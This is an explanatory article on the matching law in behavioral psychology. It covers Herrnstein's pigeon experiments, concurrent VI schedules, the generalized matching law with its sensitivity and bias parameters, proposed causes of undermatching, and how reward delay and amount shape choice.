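# The matching law: how animals, people and learning systems divide effort between rewarded activities

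## What did Herrnstein find when pigeons chose between two rewards?

The matching law, a rule from the psychology of learning, describes how an animal chooses among two or more activities that each bring a reward now and then. Under the law, the animal divides its behavior among them in proportion to the rewards each one brings. If a pigeon follows the law and gets two thirds of its food by pecking a disk on the left and one third from a disk on the right, it will give the left disk two thirds of its pecks. Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard University, reported this pattern in pigeons in 1961. Researchers have since found it, at least roughly, in mice, rats, monkeys and people, according to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021), although in most studies the animals favor the better option somewhat less than the law predicts.

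By 1961, psychologists already knew that rewards make behavior more frequent. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had written of a "law of effect" half a century earlier, but his law was not quantitative. If a pigeon got twice as much food from one disk as from another, psychologists could predict that it would peck the richer disk more, but not how much more. Herrnstein was still criticizing this gap in 1970, in his review *On the Law of Effect* (published in Portuguese as *Sobre a Lei do Efeito*, 2008).

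### Schedules of reward

A reinforcer, or reward in everyday language, is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. In the laboratory, the reinforcer is usually food, and the behavior is usually something an animal can repeat for hours without tiring, such as pecking a lit disk (a "key") or pressing a lever. Not every response has to be rewarded. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who founded this kind of research, began to ration rewards one Saturday afternoon because he was running out of the food pellets he made by hand for his rats. The rule that determines which responses are rewarded is called a schedule of reinforcement. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) catalogued fifteen kinds, using some 70,000 hours of recordings.

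Two of these schedules matter most for the study of choice. On a variable-interval (VI) schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and then waits until the next response collects it. A mailbox works in a similar way. Letters arrive at irregular times and stay there until someone looks, and checking more often doesn't bring more of them. "VI 3" means that the wait averages three minutes. On a variable-ratio (VR) schedule, each response has a fixed chance of reward, however much time has passed. A slot machine works like this, so twice as many pulls produce twice as many wins on average. On an extinction schedule, no response produces a reward.

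Concurrent schedules run at the same time, each with its own rule for delivering rewards. A pair of concurrent VI schedules is roughly like having a fishing line in each of two ponds. A fish can take either hook at any moment, but the angler can reel in only the line he is standing beside. Experimenters often add a changeover delay, a short period after each switch when no reward can be collected. With a 1.5-second delay, a pigeon that switches from the left key to the right must peck the right key once to start the delay and again after it ends before it can get any food there.

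VI schedules suited Herrnstein's experiment because they let him set the proportion of rewards from each key while leaving the bird free to peck as it liked. As long as the bird visits both keys fairly often, the timers determine how many rewards it gets from each, and how it divides its pecks makes very little difference. Two VR schedules would not have worked, because the bird's choices would have determined where most of its rewards came from.

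### The 1961 experiment

Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), used three adult male pigeons that had never been in an experiment. He kept them hungry, at 80% of the weight they reached with unlimited food. The chamber had two keys 4.5 inches apart, the left one red and the right one white, and a rewarded peck gave the bird four seconds' access to grain. In two preliminary sessions, a peck produced grain only if the previous reward had come from the other key. The birds soon alternated between the keys almost perfectly, so they began the main experiment in the habit of dividing their pecks evenly.

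From then on each key had its own VI schedule, and a reward on one key did not affect the other's timer. Herrnstein varied the two mean intervals, x and y, but always chose them so that 1/x + 1/y = 1/1.5. This kept the combined interval at 1.5 minutes, or 40 rewards an hour, and changed only how the rewards were split between the keys.

| Mean intervals on the two keys (minutes) | Rewards per hour on each key | Share of rewards on the richer key |
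|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 2.25 and 4.5 | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% |
| 1.8 and 9 | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% |
| 1.5 and extinction | 40 and 0 | 100% |

A session ended after 60 rewards, which took about 90 minutes. The birds spent between 16 and 45 sessions on each arrangement before Herrnstein changed it, and one bird completed 281 sessions in all. A changeover delay of 1.5 seconds applied for most of that time. Herrnstein pooled the last five sessions of each arrangement and calculated the left key's share of the pecks and its share of the rewards.

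With the delay in place, each key's share of the pecks was nearly the same as its share of the food. A bird that got about 17% of its food from one key gave that key close to 17% of its pecks. The largest gap between the two shares was about 8 percentage points, and the gaps showed no regular pattern.

Herrnstein had less evidence than the fame of his result might suggest. The three birds supplied 14 data points with the delay. Three came from equal schedules, where a bird pecking at random would also score 50%, and two came from extinction, where almost any theory predicts that the bird will abandon the key that no longer gives food. That leaves nine points that test the idea, and one bird contributed only one of them. The nine are persuasive because they fall close to the diagonal line on Herrnstein's graph. That line has no free parameters to adjust to the data, so the points could have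 fallen far from it.

### The equation

Let B1 and B2 be the numbers of responses to the two options and R1 and R2 the numbers of rewards obtained from them. The matching law in its original form, which researchers now call strict matching, is

B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2).

With mean intervals of 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, the richer key yields 60/2.25 = 26.7 rewards an hour and the poorer key 60/4.5 = 13.3, so the richer key provides two thirds of the total (26.7/40). In his 1970 review, Herrnstein put the birds' output at roughly 100 pecks per reward, which comes to about 4,000 pecks an hour. Under the matching law, a bird should give about 2,667 of those pecks to the richer key and 1,333 to the poorer one.

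The agreement between the two shares was a fact about the pigeons and could not have come from the procedure alone. If rewards had come as fast as the bird could peck, every peck would have been rewarded and the shares would have had to be equal. If every second or third peck had been rewarded, the shares would still have had little room to differ. According to the 1970 review, the only arithmetical limit is that a bird cannot collect more rewards from a key than it makes pecks there. At 100 pecks per reward, a bird that got half its food from the left key could have made anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5% of its pecks on that key. (The practical range is narrower, since a bird that almost never visits a key will miss some of the rewards there.)

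Strict matching can also be put in terms of what each peck earns, and much of the later theory depends on this version. Gallistel, in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, separates two quantities that are easy to mix up. Income is the reward an animal obtains from an option per unit of time overall, whatever it was doing during that time. Return is the reward it obtains per unit of effort spent on that option, so it is income divided by investment. In the example the richer key has twice the income of the poorer one, 26.7 rewards an hour against 13.3. But the bird also pecks it twice as often, and the returns are therefore the same:

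- 26.7 rewards for 2,667 pecks is one reward per 100 pecks.
- 13.3 rewards for 1,333 pecks is also one reward per 100 pecks.

This holds generally, because rearranging the matching equation gives R1/B1 = R2/B2, provided the animal uses both options. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, likewise state that, for any number of options, the expected return is equal on all those the animal chooses often enough.

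Suppose the bird departs from matching and makes 3,200 pecks on the richer key and 800 on the poorer. The timers have not changed, so the income from each key hardly changes. The richer key now gives food once per 120 pecks and the poorer one once per 60. Putting more effort into a VI option lowers its return per peck, and only one division between the two extremes makes the returns equal. Equal returns do not guarantee that this division earns the most food in total.

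Effort can be measured in time as well as pecks. By Herrnstein's later account, William Baum and Howard Rachlin found in 1969 that the law also held when the "response" was standing on one side of the chamber or the other. Once they had corrected for a preference for one side, the share of time spent on each side matched the share of rewards obtained there. In such cases, B1 and B2 are times, and return is reward per minute.

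Herrnstein first proposed that pigeons peck each key in proportion to the rewards it gives, without comparing the keys. For the two pigeons with the widest range of schedules, he plotted pecks per hour on each key against rewards per hour on that key. With one exception, the points lay near a straight line through zero, as they would if pecking were proportional to reward (p = ke, where p is pecks, e is rewards, or "eating", and k is a constant). If this holds for each key separately, k cancels out of the shares and matching follows. But Herrnstein recognized that earlier experiments with a single key had not produced such a line. Animals had pecked or pressed too much when rewards were rare, or too little when they were frequent, for proportionality to be right. His design was also a poor test of the idea. Because the total was always 40 rewards an hour, any bird that matched and kept its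 total pecking steady would have produced the same straight line, whether or not it compared the keys.

### What happened without the changeover delay

Matching broke down when Herrnstein left out the changeover delay. He tested two of the birds without it on the schedules that put about 66% of the rewards on one key. One bird gave that key 50% of its pecks and the other gave it 56%, both further from matching than any result with the delay in place.

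Herrnstein thought the birds were being rewarded for switching keys, as a third behavior alongside pecking left and pecking right. On a VI schedule, a reward that falls due while the bird is at the other key stays available, so the longer the bird has been away, the more likely it is that food is ready. Without a delay, the first peck after a switch therefore sometimes produces food at once, which makes switching more frequent. If a bird switches all the time, its share of pecks on each key drifts toward 50%, regardless of how often each key produces food. The delay prevents a switch from leading straight to food, so the constant switching dies out.

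His counts of switches fit this. The delay greatly reduced switching. When it was in place, birds also switched less as the rewards on the two keys became more unequal, an effect that was absent without the delay.

The comparison is flawed because both birds worked on the unequal schedules without the delay first, soon after their training in alternation, and never returned to that condition after the delay was added. Some of the improvement could have come from longer practice, since the birds had only 16 and 18 sessions without the delay and then 45 and 43 with it. They did return to equal schedules without a delay, so the evidence on switching itself covers both adding and removing the delay.

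Gallistel describes the same problem from the animal's side. If switching between options takes no time, the animal can in effect use both at once, like a gambler playing two machines side by side, and there is no real choice to measure. He estimates that matching requires a switching time of at least a second or two. A formal delay is only one way to impose this. In his own experiments with rats, the two levers were in separate alcoves, and a rat took at least a second and a half to get from one to the other.

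In 1970, Herrnstein illustrated the argument with an extreme case, a procedure that rewards only a left peck followed by a right peck and always delivers the food on the right. Pecks will split about 50–50 between left and right, and rewards 0–100. This looks like a gross violation of the matching law only because each peck is counted as a separate choice, when the bird is making one response with two parts. When there is no delay, left–right sequences that happen to be rewarded may create the same confusion.

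If experimenters can adjust the delay until matching appears, the result might be an accident of the 1.5 seconds Herrnstein chose. Herrnstein himself suggested in 1961 that a longer delay might make pigeons favor the richer key more than matching predicts. In 1967, Richard Shull and Stanley Pliskoff tested delays from 0 to 20 seconds with rats that worked for electrical stimulation of the brain. According to the 1970 review, matching appeared once the delay passed a certain minimum and held at all longer delays. This is good evidence that matching was not an accident of Herrnstein's chosen delay, and it came from a different species and a different reward. Researchers later added two adjustable terms to the equation to account for the many smaller departures from strict matching.

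### Obtained and scheduled rewards

The longer delays in the rat experiment also changed how many rewards the animals collected. This matters because R1 and R2 in the matching law are the rewards an animal obtains, not the rewards the experimenter has programmed. Herrnstein explained in a footnote to the 1961 paper that the stated mean of a VI schedule is the minimum average interval between rewards, since an animal that responds slowly leaves rewards waiting. His pigeons pecked so fast that their actual average interval nearly equaled the stated one.

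The rate at which a bird obtains rewards can differ greatly from the scheduled rate. Suppose a bird makes only a brief visit to the 4.5-minute key every 15 minutes. Only one reward can be waiting at a time, so the bird collects at most 4 an hour there instead of the scheduled 13.3. If it collects those 4 and still gets 26.7 an hour from the other key, the poorer key supplies 4/30.7, or about 13%, of its rewards. Matching then means giving that key 13% of its pecks, rather than the 33% that would match the scheduled rates.

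A bird that pecks only the richer key also gets all its rewards there, so both shares are 100% and the equation holds. The schedules alone therefore do not determine what an animal must do to satisfy the law, because its behavior helps to determine both sides of the equation. This matters little with VI schedules and regular visits to both keys, because the rewards are then close to fixed in advance. It matters much more with ratio schedules. If one option gives a reward on average once per 50 responses and the other once per 200, those returns stay the same however the animal divides its effort. Since they can never be equal, the animal can satisfy the law only by dropping one option entirely, and the equation does not determine which one.

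### Matching and probability matching

That last point separates the law from the similarly named probability matching, which means choosing an option as often as it would pay if chosen. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, give the standard example of two buttons, one of which pays on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. The chances stay the same whatever the player does. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time. Someone who matches probabilities presses it on only 70% of trials and wins 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

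Now apply the matching law to 100 trials of each strategy.

| | Choices of the better button | Rewards from the better button | Rewards from the other button | Share of choices | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better button | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability matching | 70 | 49 | 9 | 70% | 84% |

Choosing only the better button satisfies the matching law. Probability matching violates it, because the player makes 70% of their choices on a button that supplies 84% of the rewards. The unequal returns, 0.7 rewards per press on one button and 0.3 on the other, also show the violation. Sakai and Fukai warn against confusing the two rules because, when the odds are fixed, the choice that earns the most obeys the matching law but breaks probability matching.

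Herrnstein showed in 1970 how the two rules are mathematically connected. Under probability matching, the ratio of choices equals the ratio of the payoff chances, and each chance is the rewards obtained (R) divided by the choices made (B). This gives B1/B2 = (R1/B1)/(R2/B2), which simplifies to B1/B2 = √(R1/R2), so the choice ratio is the square root of the reward ratio. In the example, the reward ratio is 49 to 9, and its square root is 7 to 3, which matches the player's 70 to 30 split of choices.

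Herrnstein regarded reports of probability matching as the main opposition to his law, but he doubted them because animals facing fixed odds often settled on one option. Newer evidence is mixed. Saldana and colleagues found that people choosing between two shapes tended to match probabilities or fall somewhere between that and exclusive choice. Guinea baboons on a very similar task mostly settled on the better shape, which fits the matching law more closely when the odds are fixed.

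## How closely do animals match?

Animals usually come close to strict matching, but most give the richer option slightly less than its share. Researchers measure this shortfall with an equation that the psychologist William Baum published in 1974 in *On Two Types of Deviation from the Matching Law*. One parameter describes how strongly choice follows reward, and the other describes a standing preference for one option.

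### The generalized matching law

Strict matching is B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2). Turning both fractions upside down gives 1 + B2/B1 = 1 + R2/R1, and therefore

B1/B2 = R1/R2.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(B1/B2) = log(R1/R2). On a graph of log response ratios against log reward ratios, strict matching is a straight line through zero with a slope of 1. Logarithms also treat the two options alike, since a ratio of 4 to 1 lies as far above zero as 1 to 4 lies below it. The generalized matching law lets the line have any slope, a, and any height, log b:

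log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b.

Without the logarithms, this is

B1/B2 = b(R1/R2)^a.

The two extra parameters describe departures from strict matching that experimenters kept finding, and strict matching itself does not imply them. The slope a is the animal's sensitivity to the reward ratio. At a = 0 the animal ignores the ratio, and at a = 1 (with b = 1) it matches strictly. Values below 1 mean undermatching and values above 1 mean overmatching. The square-root rule that follows from probability matching is the case a = 0.5. The parameter b is bias, a constant preference that differences in reward rate do not explain. For example, a pigeon might peck the left key more because the key is easier to reach or because the pigeon likes its color.

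Suppose option 1 supplies four rewards for every one from option 2. A strict matcher makes 80% of its responses on option 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 1, the response ratio is 4^0.8, or about 3.03 to 1, so option 1 gets about 75% of responses. Option 1 then brings in four times the reward for about three times the responses, so each response there earns about 32% more than a response on option 2.

With b = 1.5, the response ratio becomes 1.5 × 3.03, or 4.55 to 1, and option 1 gets 82% of responses. This animal undermatches, but judged from this condition alone it would seem to overmatch slightly. Its low sensitivity shows up when the experimenter varies the reward ratio.

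| Reward ratio (option 1 to option 2) | Share of responses on option 1, strict matching | With a = 0.8, b = 1 | With a = 0.8, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 75% | 82% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 25% | 33% |

The equation extends to any number of options. Baum explains in *Mathematics and Theory in Behavior Analysis* (2012) that each option then has its own bias, though researchers usually assume the same sensitivity for all of them. An option's share of behavior is its b × R^a divided by the sum of b × R^a over all the options. With no bias and a = 0.8, three options that yield 60, 30 and 10 rewards an hour would get about 55%, 32% and 13% of the responses.

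### Estimating sensitivity and bias

To estimate a and b, an experimenter runs the same animal through several conditions, each with a different reward ratio, and waits in each until its behavior settles. The experimenter then usually fits a straight line to the logarithms of the response and reward ratios, as *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* describes. The slope of the line is a, and its height where the rewards are equal is log b. The animal in the last column of the table has log response ratios of 0.658 and −0.306 when the log reward ratios are 0.602 and −0.602. The line therefore rises 0.963 over a run of 1.204, which gives a = 0.8. Its height at the midpoint is 0.176, the logarithm of 1.5, so b = 1.5.

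Real data are noisy, so two conditions are not enough. Stoilova, Wette and Stüttgen (2019), in *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm*, tested three thirsty rats that poked their noses into a left or a right port to earn water. Each rat worked on five pairs of random-interval schedules, which are closely related to VI schedules, for three days per pair, and the analysis used only the third day. A plot of response shares against reward shares looked like matching, but the log plot showed that all three rats had slopes below 1, with very little bias toward either port.

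Researchers also report R², the fraction of the variation in the log response ratios that the line accounts for. A high R² means that the points lie near a straight line, but the animal may still not match. An animal with a = 0.5, for example, can have an R² of nearly 1.

### Typical values

Baum's 1979 review, *Matching, Undermatching, and Overmatching in Studies of Choice*, analyzed 103 sets of data from 23 studies. Nearly all of them fitted the equation well. When Baum counted responses, *a* tended to fall below 1, but when he measured time, it clustered around 1. Based on statistical tests, he accepted any *a* between 0.90 and 1.11 as a good approximation to matching. At a reward ratio of 4 to 1, that range corresponds to 78% to 82% of the behavior going to the richer option. Of the two experimenters who had supplied the most data, one generally found matching and the other undermatching,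 which Baum attributed to differences in procedure. In 1982, John Wearden and Iain Burgess reviewed the studies published since Baum's review and again found that undermatching was the usual result.

The largest of these comparisons for standard VI schedules with a published average is *Comparing the Generalized Matching Law and Contingency Discriminability Model as Accounts of Concurrent Schedule Performance* (Sutton, Grace and colleagues, 2008). It pooled 20 studies of pigeons and rats, with 886 data points for responses and 774 for time. The average a was 0.72 for responses and 0.81 for time, and the line accounted for about 95% and 96% of the variation. At those sensitivities, an option rewarded four times as often as the other would get 73% of responses and 75% of time.

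These averages are probably somewhat low. Sutton and his colleagues left out studies with strong overmatching because one of the two models they were comparing could not produce it. Two studies from a single laboratory also supplied 403 of the 886 response points. Both varied the overall reward rate, and at least one included very lean schedules, which lower sensitivity. A 2026 paper on people's social choices, *Within-Session Matching Analyses*, gives the usual figures for nonhuman animals as an a of about 0.8 and an R² of at least 0.9.

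People can be much less sensitive. In a card task with changing rewards, *Inferring reward prediction errors in patients with schizophrenia* found a sensitivity (*a*) of 0.37 in healthy volunteers. However, the volunteers had only 70 trials with each arrangement of rewards, while a laboratory pigeon may have weeks.

### Why animals undermatch

The oldest explanation of undermatching is Herrnstein's, that animals get rewarded for switching. His two birds without a changeover delay had sensitivities of roughly 0 and 0.4, assuming they had no bias. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which animals must make a fixed number of responses to change over, where they tend to overmatch. So making switching harder can raise the sensitivity a from well below 1 to above 1.

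But frequent switching does not seem to change how much an animal values each option. Williams and Bell (1999), in *Preference after training with differential changeover delays*, trained animals on two pairs of schedules, one with short delays and one with long. The animals switched more often when the delays were short, but roughly matched in both pairs. The experimenters then offered new combinations, such as the two VI 30-second options, one from each pair. An option's original delay had no consistent effect on preference, while a higher reward rate always did. Rewarded switching therefore seems to distort choice while the animal is working on the schedules, without changing its underlying preferences. It also cannot easily explain the undermatching that remains when a delay is in force.

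### Confusion about which option paid

An animal may also lose track of where its rewards came from. Michael Davison and P. E. Jenkins turned this idea into an equation in 1985. They supposed that a fraction p of the rewards from each option strengthens the other option by mistake:

B1/B2 = b(R1 − pR1 + pR2)/(R2 − pR2 + pR1).

When p = 0 and there is no bias, the animal matches strictly. When p = 0.5, it cannot tell the options apart and ignores the reward ratio. Suppose it gets 80 rewards from option 1 and 20 from option 2, with p = 0.11, the average that Sutton's group found for responses. The animal mistakenly credits 8.8 of option 1's rewards to option 2 and 2.2 of option 2's rewards to option 1, so it behaves as if the split were 73.4 to 26.6. The generalized law with a = 0.72 gives almost the same answer.

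The two equations give different predictions when the reward ratio is extreme. At 99 to 1, the generalized law with a = 0.72 predicts about 27 responses to 1, while the confusion equation predicts only 7.5 to 1. Under the confusion equation, the animal always credits some of the richer option's rewards to the poorer one, so its response ratio cannot rise above 8.1 to 1, however extreme the reward ratio. On logarithmic axes, the confusion equation forms a shallow S that flattens toward both ends.

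Most experiments use ratios between 10 to 1 and 1 to 10, where the S-shaped curve is nearly straight. When Sutton and colleagues generated artificial data from either equation over that range, the other equation accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation. Because a single experiment is unlikely to distinguish the two equations, the researchers fitted both to every animal in the 20 studies and pooled the errors. If choice follows a straight line, the errors of the confusion equation should form a particular curve, and they did, for both responses and time. The errors of the generalized law showed no significant pattern. The researchers found the same result when they excluded the two large studies from one laboratory.

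This is good evidence against the confusion equation as a general account of undermatching. It also counts against the simpler idea that animals undermatch because they make a fixed fraction of their choices at random. *Entropy-based metrics* lists excessive randomness among the possible causes of undermatching, along with failure to notice the better option and poor tracking of which choice was rewarded. An unbiased animal that matches most of the time but picks a side by coin toss on a fixed fraction of its choices follows the confusion equation exactly, with p equal to half that fraction, so the pooled errors fit this idea equally badly.

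Confusion may still matter where the options are hard to tell apart. Davison and B. M. Jones, whose 1995 data had favored the confusion equation, used a single main key for both schedules and marked each schedule with a light that differed only in brightness. Sutton's group could not test whether this setup explained the 1995 result, because only three of its 20 studies used such a key.

### Brief visits to the poorer option

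Baum and two colleagues proposed in 1999 that pigeons stay at the richer key most of the time and only briefly check the poorer one. They found that visits to the poorer key were short and roughly constant in length. The birds made too many of these visits for strict matching, so they had a bias toward whichever key was poorer. Ordinary bias, by contrast, stays with the same key when the schedules are swapped.

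A bias of this sort can look like low sensitivity. Suppose a bird's ratio of responses on the richer key to responses on the leaner key is always three quarters of the reward ratio. When rewards favor the left key 4 to 1, it pecks left and right 3 to 1. When they favor the right key by the same ratio, it pecks 1 to 3. A single line through these two points has a slope of 0.79, although on each side of equality the bird's response ratio rises in full proportion to the reward ratio. At 16 to 1, the bird would peck 12 to 1, while the single line predicts 9 to 1.

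The 1999 experiment, with four pigeons, found the pattern of errors that this account requires. Sutton and colleagues looked for it in their larger collection of data sets and did not find it. But in 2002 Baum had reanalyzed one of the large data sets in that collection and reported evidence of the same visiting pattern, so Sutton and colleagues left the question open. Birds may well fix on the richer key and sample the other, but this habit probably doesn't account for most undermatching.

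### The cost of a detailed policy

In the newest of the four explanations, animals undermatch to save mental effort. Bari and Gershman (2023), in *Undermatching Is a Consequence of Policy Compression*, assume that an animal wants both reward and a simple policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, or "state". They measure its complexity by how much the animal's choices depend on the state. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and Lak give each action a penalty of log[P(action given state)/P(action)], where P(action) is how often the animal takes that action across all states. Complexity is the average penalty.

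An animal might face two equally common states, one where the left option is richer by 4 to 1 and one where the right option is. If it matches strictly, it picks the richer side 80% of the time in each state, and its policy has a complexity of 0.28 bits. If it picks the richer side only 75% of the time, the complexity drops to 0.19 bits, about a third less. A fifty-fifty split in both states has zero complexity. An animal with too little capacity shifts its choices in each state toward its average across states, which here means choosing the poorer side more often.

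Bari and Gershman's theory implies that animals with limited capacity can match or undermatch but never overmatch. They tested a prediction about which task conditions make undermatching worse, and data from mice supported it. In patients with Parkinson's disease, undermatching was weaker when levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, were higher. Bari and Gershman interpret this as a sign that dopamine allows more complex policies. The link is indirect because dopamine also affects learning and motivation.

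The theory suits tasks in which the animal has to distinguish several states, but it is harder to apply to a pigeon that faces one pair of schedules for a month. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* (2025) points out that a fixed way of dividing choices has zero complexity, because it doesn't distinguish between states. The pigeon could therefore match strictly without adding any complexity. The theory could explain its undermatching only as a habit left over from earlier conditions, which is close to saying that the pigeon learns slowly. The theory also doesn't explain the overmatching that follows when switching carries a penalty, unless one adds a term for that penalty.

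### Sensitivity and the overall reward rate

None of these four accounts has displaced the others, and sensitivity may depend on several causes at once. One clue to the causes is that sensitivity changes with the overall rate of reward. In one experiment, six pigeons received rewards at overall rates ranging from 10 a minute to 0.22 a minute, or about one every four and a half minutes. The generalized law fitted the data at each rate, but sensitivity, a, fell as rewards became scarcer. Strictly, this contradicts the equation with a constant a, under which a bird that gets 40 and 10 rewards an hour from two options should divide its behavior exactly like one that gets 4 and 1.

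Avellaneda and colleagues (2025), in *Further assessment of a model of changeover behavior*, propose that *a* depends on the overall reward rate. In their model, the lengths of an animal's visits to each option follow an exponential distribution, so the animal is as likely to leave in the next second whether it has just arrived or has been there a while. An earlier version of the model had shown some limitations on data from two long published experiments, apparently because the passage of time had affected the animals' behavior. To address these limitations, they tested rats on 35 combinations of overall and relative reward rates, picking a new one for each session without any signal to the rat. When *a* could vary with the overall reward rate, the model described the new results satisfactorily. Its extra parameters are meant to capture how easily the animal can tell the options apart and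 how large the penalty for switching is.

Avellaneda's doctoral dissertation, *The Augmented Matching Law* (2026), applied that interpretation. The model captured the effect of increasing the time rats needed to get from one lever to the other. An attempt to make the sources of food harder to distinguish did not affect the rats, so the model's parameter for confusion remains untested. The model also described choices among more than two options. For now, the dependence on overall reward rate has better support than the proposed reasons for it.

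### Wild pigeons and gambling rats

The pigeons in most of these experiments were hungry and lived in cages, so matching might be a product of the laboratory. In 1974, Baum tried the procedure on a flock of wild pigeons that could come and go freely and peck at two keys for grain. The flock divided its pecks between the keys in roughly the same proportions as the rewards it got from them. About 20 birds took part, but the data consist of five points for the whole group, so they cannot show whether each bird matched. A flock could match even if some of its members used only the left key and others only the right. A separate study provides some evidence about individual birds. A single pigeon that lived in the apparatus and got all its food from two disks divided its pecks between them in proportion to the food it got from each.

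Groups of animals spread out over patches of food in a similar way, with more animals where there is more to eat. Ecologists call this the ideal free distribution, and *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) counts it among the matching law's successes.

The matching law poorly describes rats' choices in the rodent gambling task. A rat chooses among four holes, each with fixed odds of giving sugar pellets or a time-out, when it can get no pellets. The best hole gives two pellets 80% of the time and a ten-second time-out otherwise, for 13.7 pellets a minute. The hole with the largest prize gives four pellets 40% of the time and a 40-second time-out otherwise, for 3.3 pellets a minute. Vonder Haar, Frankot and colleagues (2022), in *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making*, fitted the generalized law to data from 109 rats, about half of which had brain injuries.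 R² was 0.39 for the uninjured rats and 0.11 for the injured ones, compared with the usual 0.9 or more. Some rats, including uninjured ones, had negative slopes because they preferred holes that gave fewer pellets per minute.

The poor fit is unsurprising given the payoffs. Fixed odds work like a VR schedule, so a rat can satisfy strict matching only by settling on one hole or on holes with equal returns, and few rats did. Vonder Haar and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not designed to test matching. They had to replace zeros before taking logarithms, and the reward rates they used appear to be pellets per minute spent on each hole. Those are returns, whereas the R in the matching law is income. The study is a weak test of the equation, but it is a good reason not to expect the fit seen on VI schedules in gambling tasks.

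### Can two free parameters fit anything?

Herrnstein's 1961 equation had no adjustable numbers. The generalized law has two, a and b, so a critic could say that it will fit almost any animal, including one that barely responds to reward. If a turns out to be 0.3, the researcher reports low sensitivity instead of rejecting the law. An R² of 0.95 is also weak evidence that the generalized law is the right equation. In Sutton and colleagues' data, the confusion equation, which describes a different relationship between reward and choice, had an average R² of 0.944 for responses, against 0.949 for the generalized law.

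Still, a and b set only the slope and height of a line. A line will fit the results of any two conditions perfectly, but it may not fit four or more, and Sutton's analysis included only studies with at least four. Once a and b are fixed, the equation rules out several patterns that animals could have shown: an S-shaped curve, a jump where the rewards are equal, and a sensitivity that fades as the reward ratio becomes extreme. The pooled data followed a straight line across reward ratios from about 18:1 to 1:18. The equation also rules out any effect of the overall reward rate, but the pigeons' choices did depend on that rate.

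The objection is stronger against a broader version of the law. Baum extends the equation so that relative behavior matches relative value. Value here includes the rate, amount and immediacy of reward, and anything else that affects choice. He grants that this may be a tautology, though a useful one. If researchers infer value from an animal's choices, no choice can contradict the law. When the law uses only reward rates, researchers count responses and rewards separately, so the data can contradict the equation.

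## What if the rewards differ in amount, delay or kind?

The broader version of the matching law is easier to test when value consists only of things an experimenter can measure, such as the rate, amount and immediacy of reward. Baum and Rachlin suggested in 1969 that these properties multiply. With a separate sensitivity for each, the equation becomes

B1/B2 = b × (R1/R2)^aR × (A1/A2)^aA × (D2/D1)^aD.

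R is still the rate of reward. A is the amount of each reward, often measured in seconds of access to grain, and D is the delay between the response and the reward. The delay ratio is inverted because a shorter delay makes a reward worth more. Researchers call 1/D the immediacy of a reward. If the two options have the same amount and delay, the amount and delay ratios equal 1 and the equation reduces to the generalized matching law.

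Suppose one key gives 2 seconds of grain after a 2-second delay, and the other gives 6 seconds of grain after 12 seconds. The two rewards come equally often and the bird has no bias. If every sensitivity is 1, the ratio of pecks on the first key to pecks on the second is (2/6) × (12/2) = 2, so the smaller, sooner reward gets two thirds of the pecks. If the bird's sensitivity to delay is 0.5 instead, the ratio falls to (2/6) × √6 = 0.82, and the smaller reward gets 45%. Researchers therefore have to measure a bird's sensitivities before they can use the equation to predict which reward it will prefer.

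Psychologists call choosing the larger, later reward "self-control" and choosing the smaller, sooner one "impulsiveness". Logue (1988), in *Research on self-control*, gives the example of choosing between a piece of cake now and a whole cake in a month. The terms describe only what the animal chooses, and Logue concedes that they may encourage people to treat animals as more human than they are.

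### Matching to immediacy

Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein tested the effect of delay in 1967. Their pigeons pecked two keys that offered same-sized rewards on equal VI schedules averaging one minute. A peck that earned food darkened the chamber, and the food arrived after a delay. The delay on one key stayed at 8 seconds for some birds and 16 for others, while the delay on the other key ranged from 1 to 30 seconds across conditions.

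The birds' share of pecks on each key roughly matched that key's share of the total immediacy, where immediacy is 1 divided by the delay. If the delays were 2 and 8 seconds, the immediacies would be 1/2 and 1/8, and a bird that matched exactly would make 80% of its pecks on the key with the shorter delay. According to Logue, later experiments with animals and adult humans also found that longer delays make a response less frequent and larger amounts make it more frequent. One experiment found the opposite effect of delay, but its only subjects were two children, and the order of its conditions may have distorted the result.

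### Why preferences reverse

The extended equation predicts that preference can switch from a smaller, sooner reward to a larger, later one when both are delayed further by the same amount. Suppose the choice is between 2 seconds of food after a delay of D seconds and 4 seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. With sensitivities of 1, the ratio of preference for the smaller reward to preference for the larger is (2/4) × (D + 4)/D. When D is close to zero, the second fraction is very large, so the smaller reward is strongly preferred. As D grows, that fraction shrinks toward 1, and preference depends mainly on the amounts. Preference should switch to the larger reward once D passes 4 seconds.

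Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six pigeons this choice. One peck committed the bird to one of the two rewards. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird chose, so picking the smaller reward gave the bird half as much food and never brought the next trial sooner. The experimenters varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds over 320 sessions in 11 months.

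When D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller reward, and by 8 seconds all six preferred the larger. At the longer delays they took the larger reward on most or all trials, whereas the equation implies only 60% at D = 12. The extreme preference isn't very surprising, since every choice led to food and no food built up on the other key while the bird was away. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one every time. An equation with only the current amounts and delays can't explain those two birds' choices, so their history must have mattered too. Logue lists past experience among the causes of self-control.

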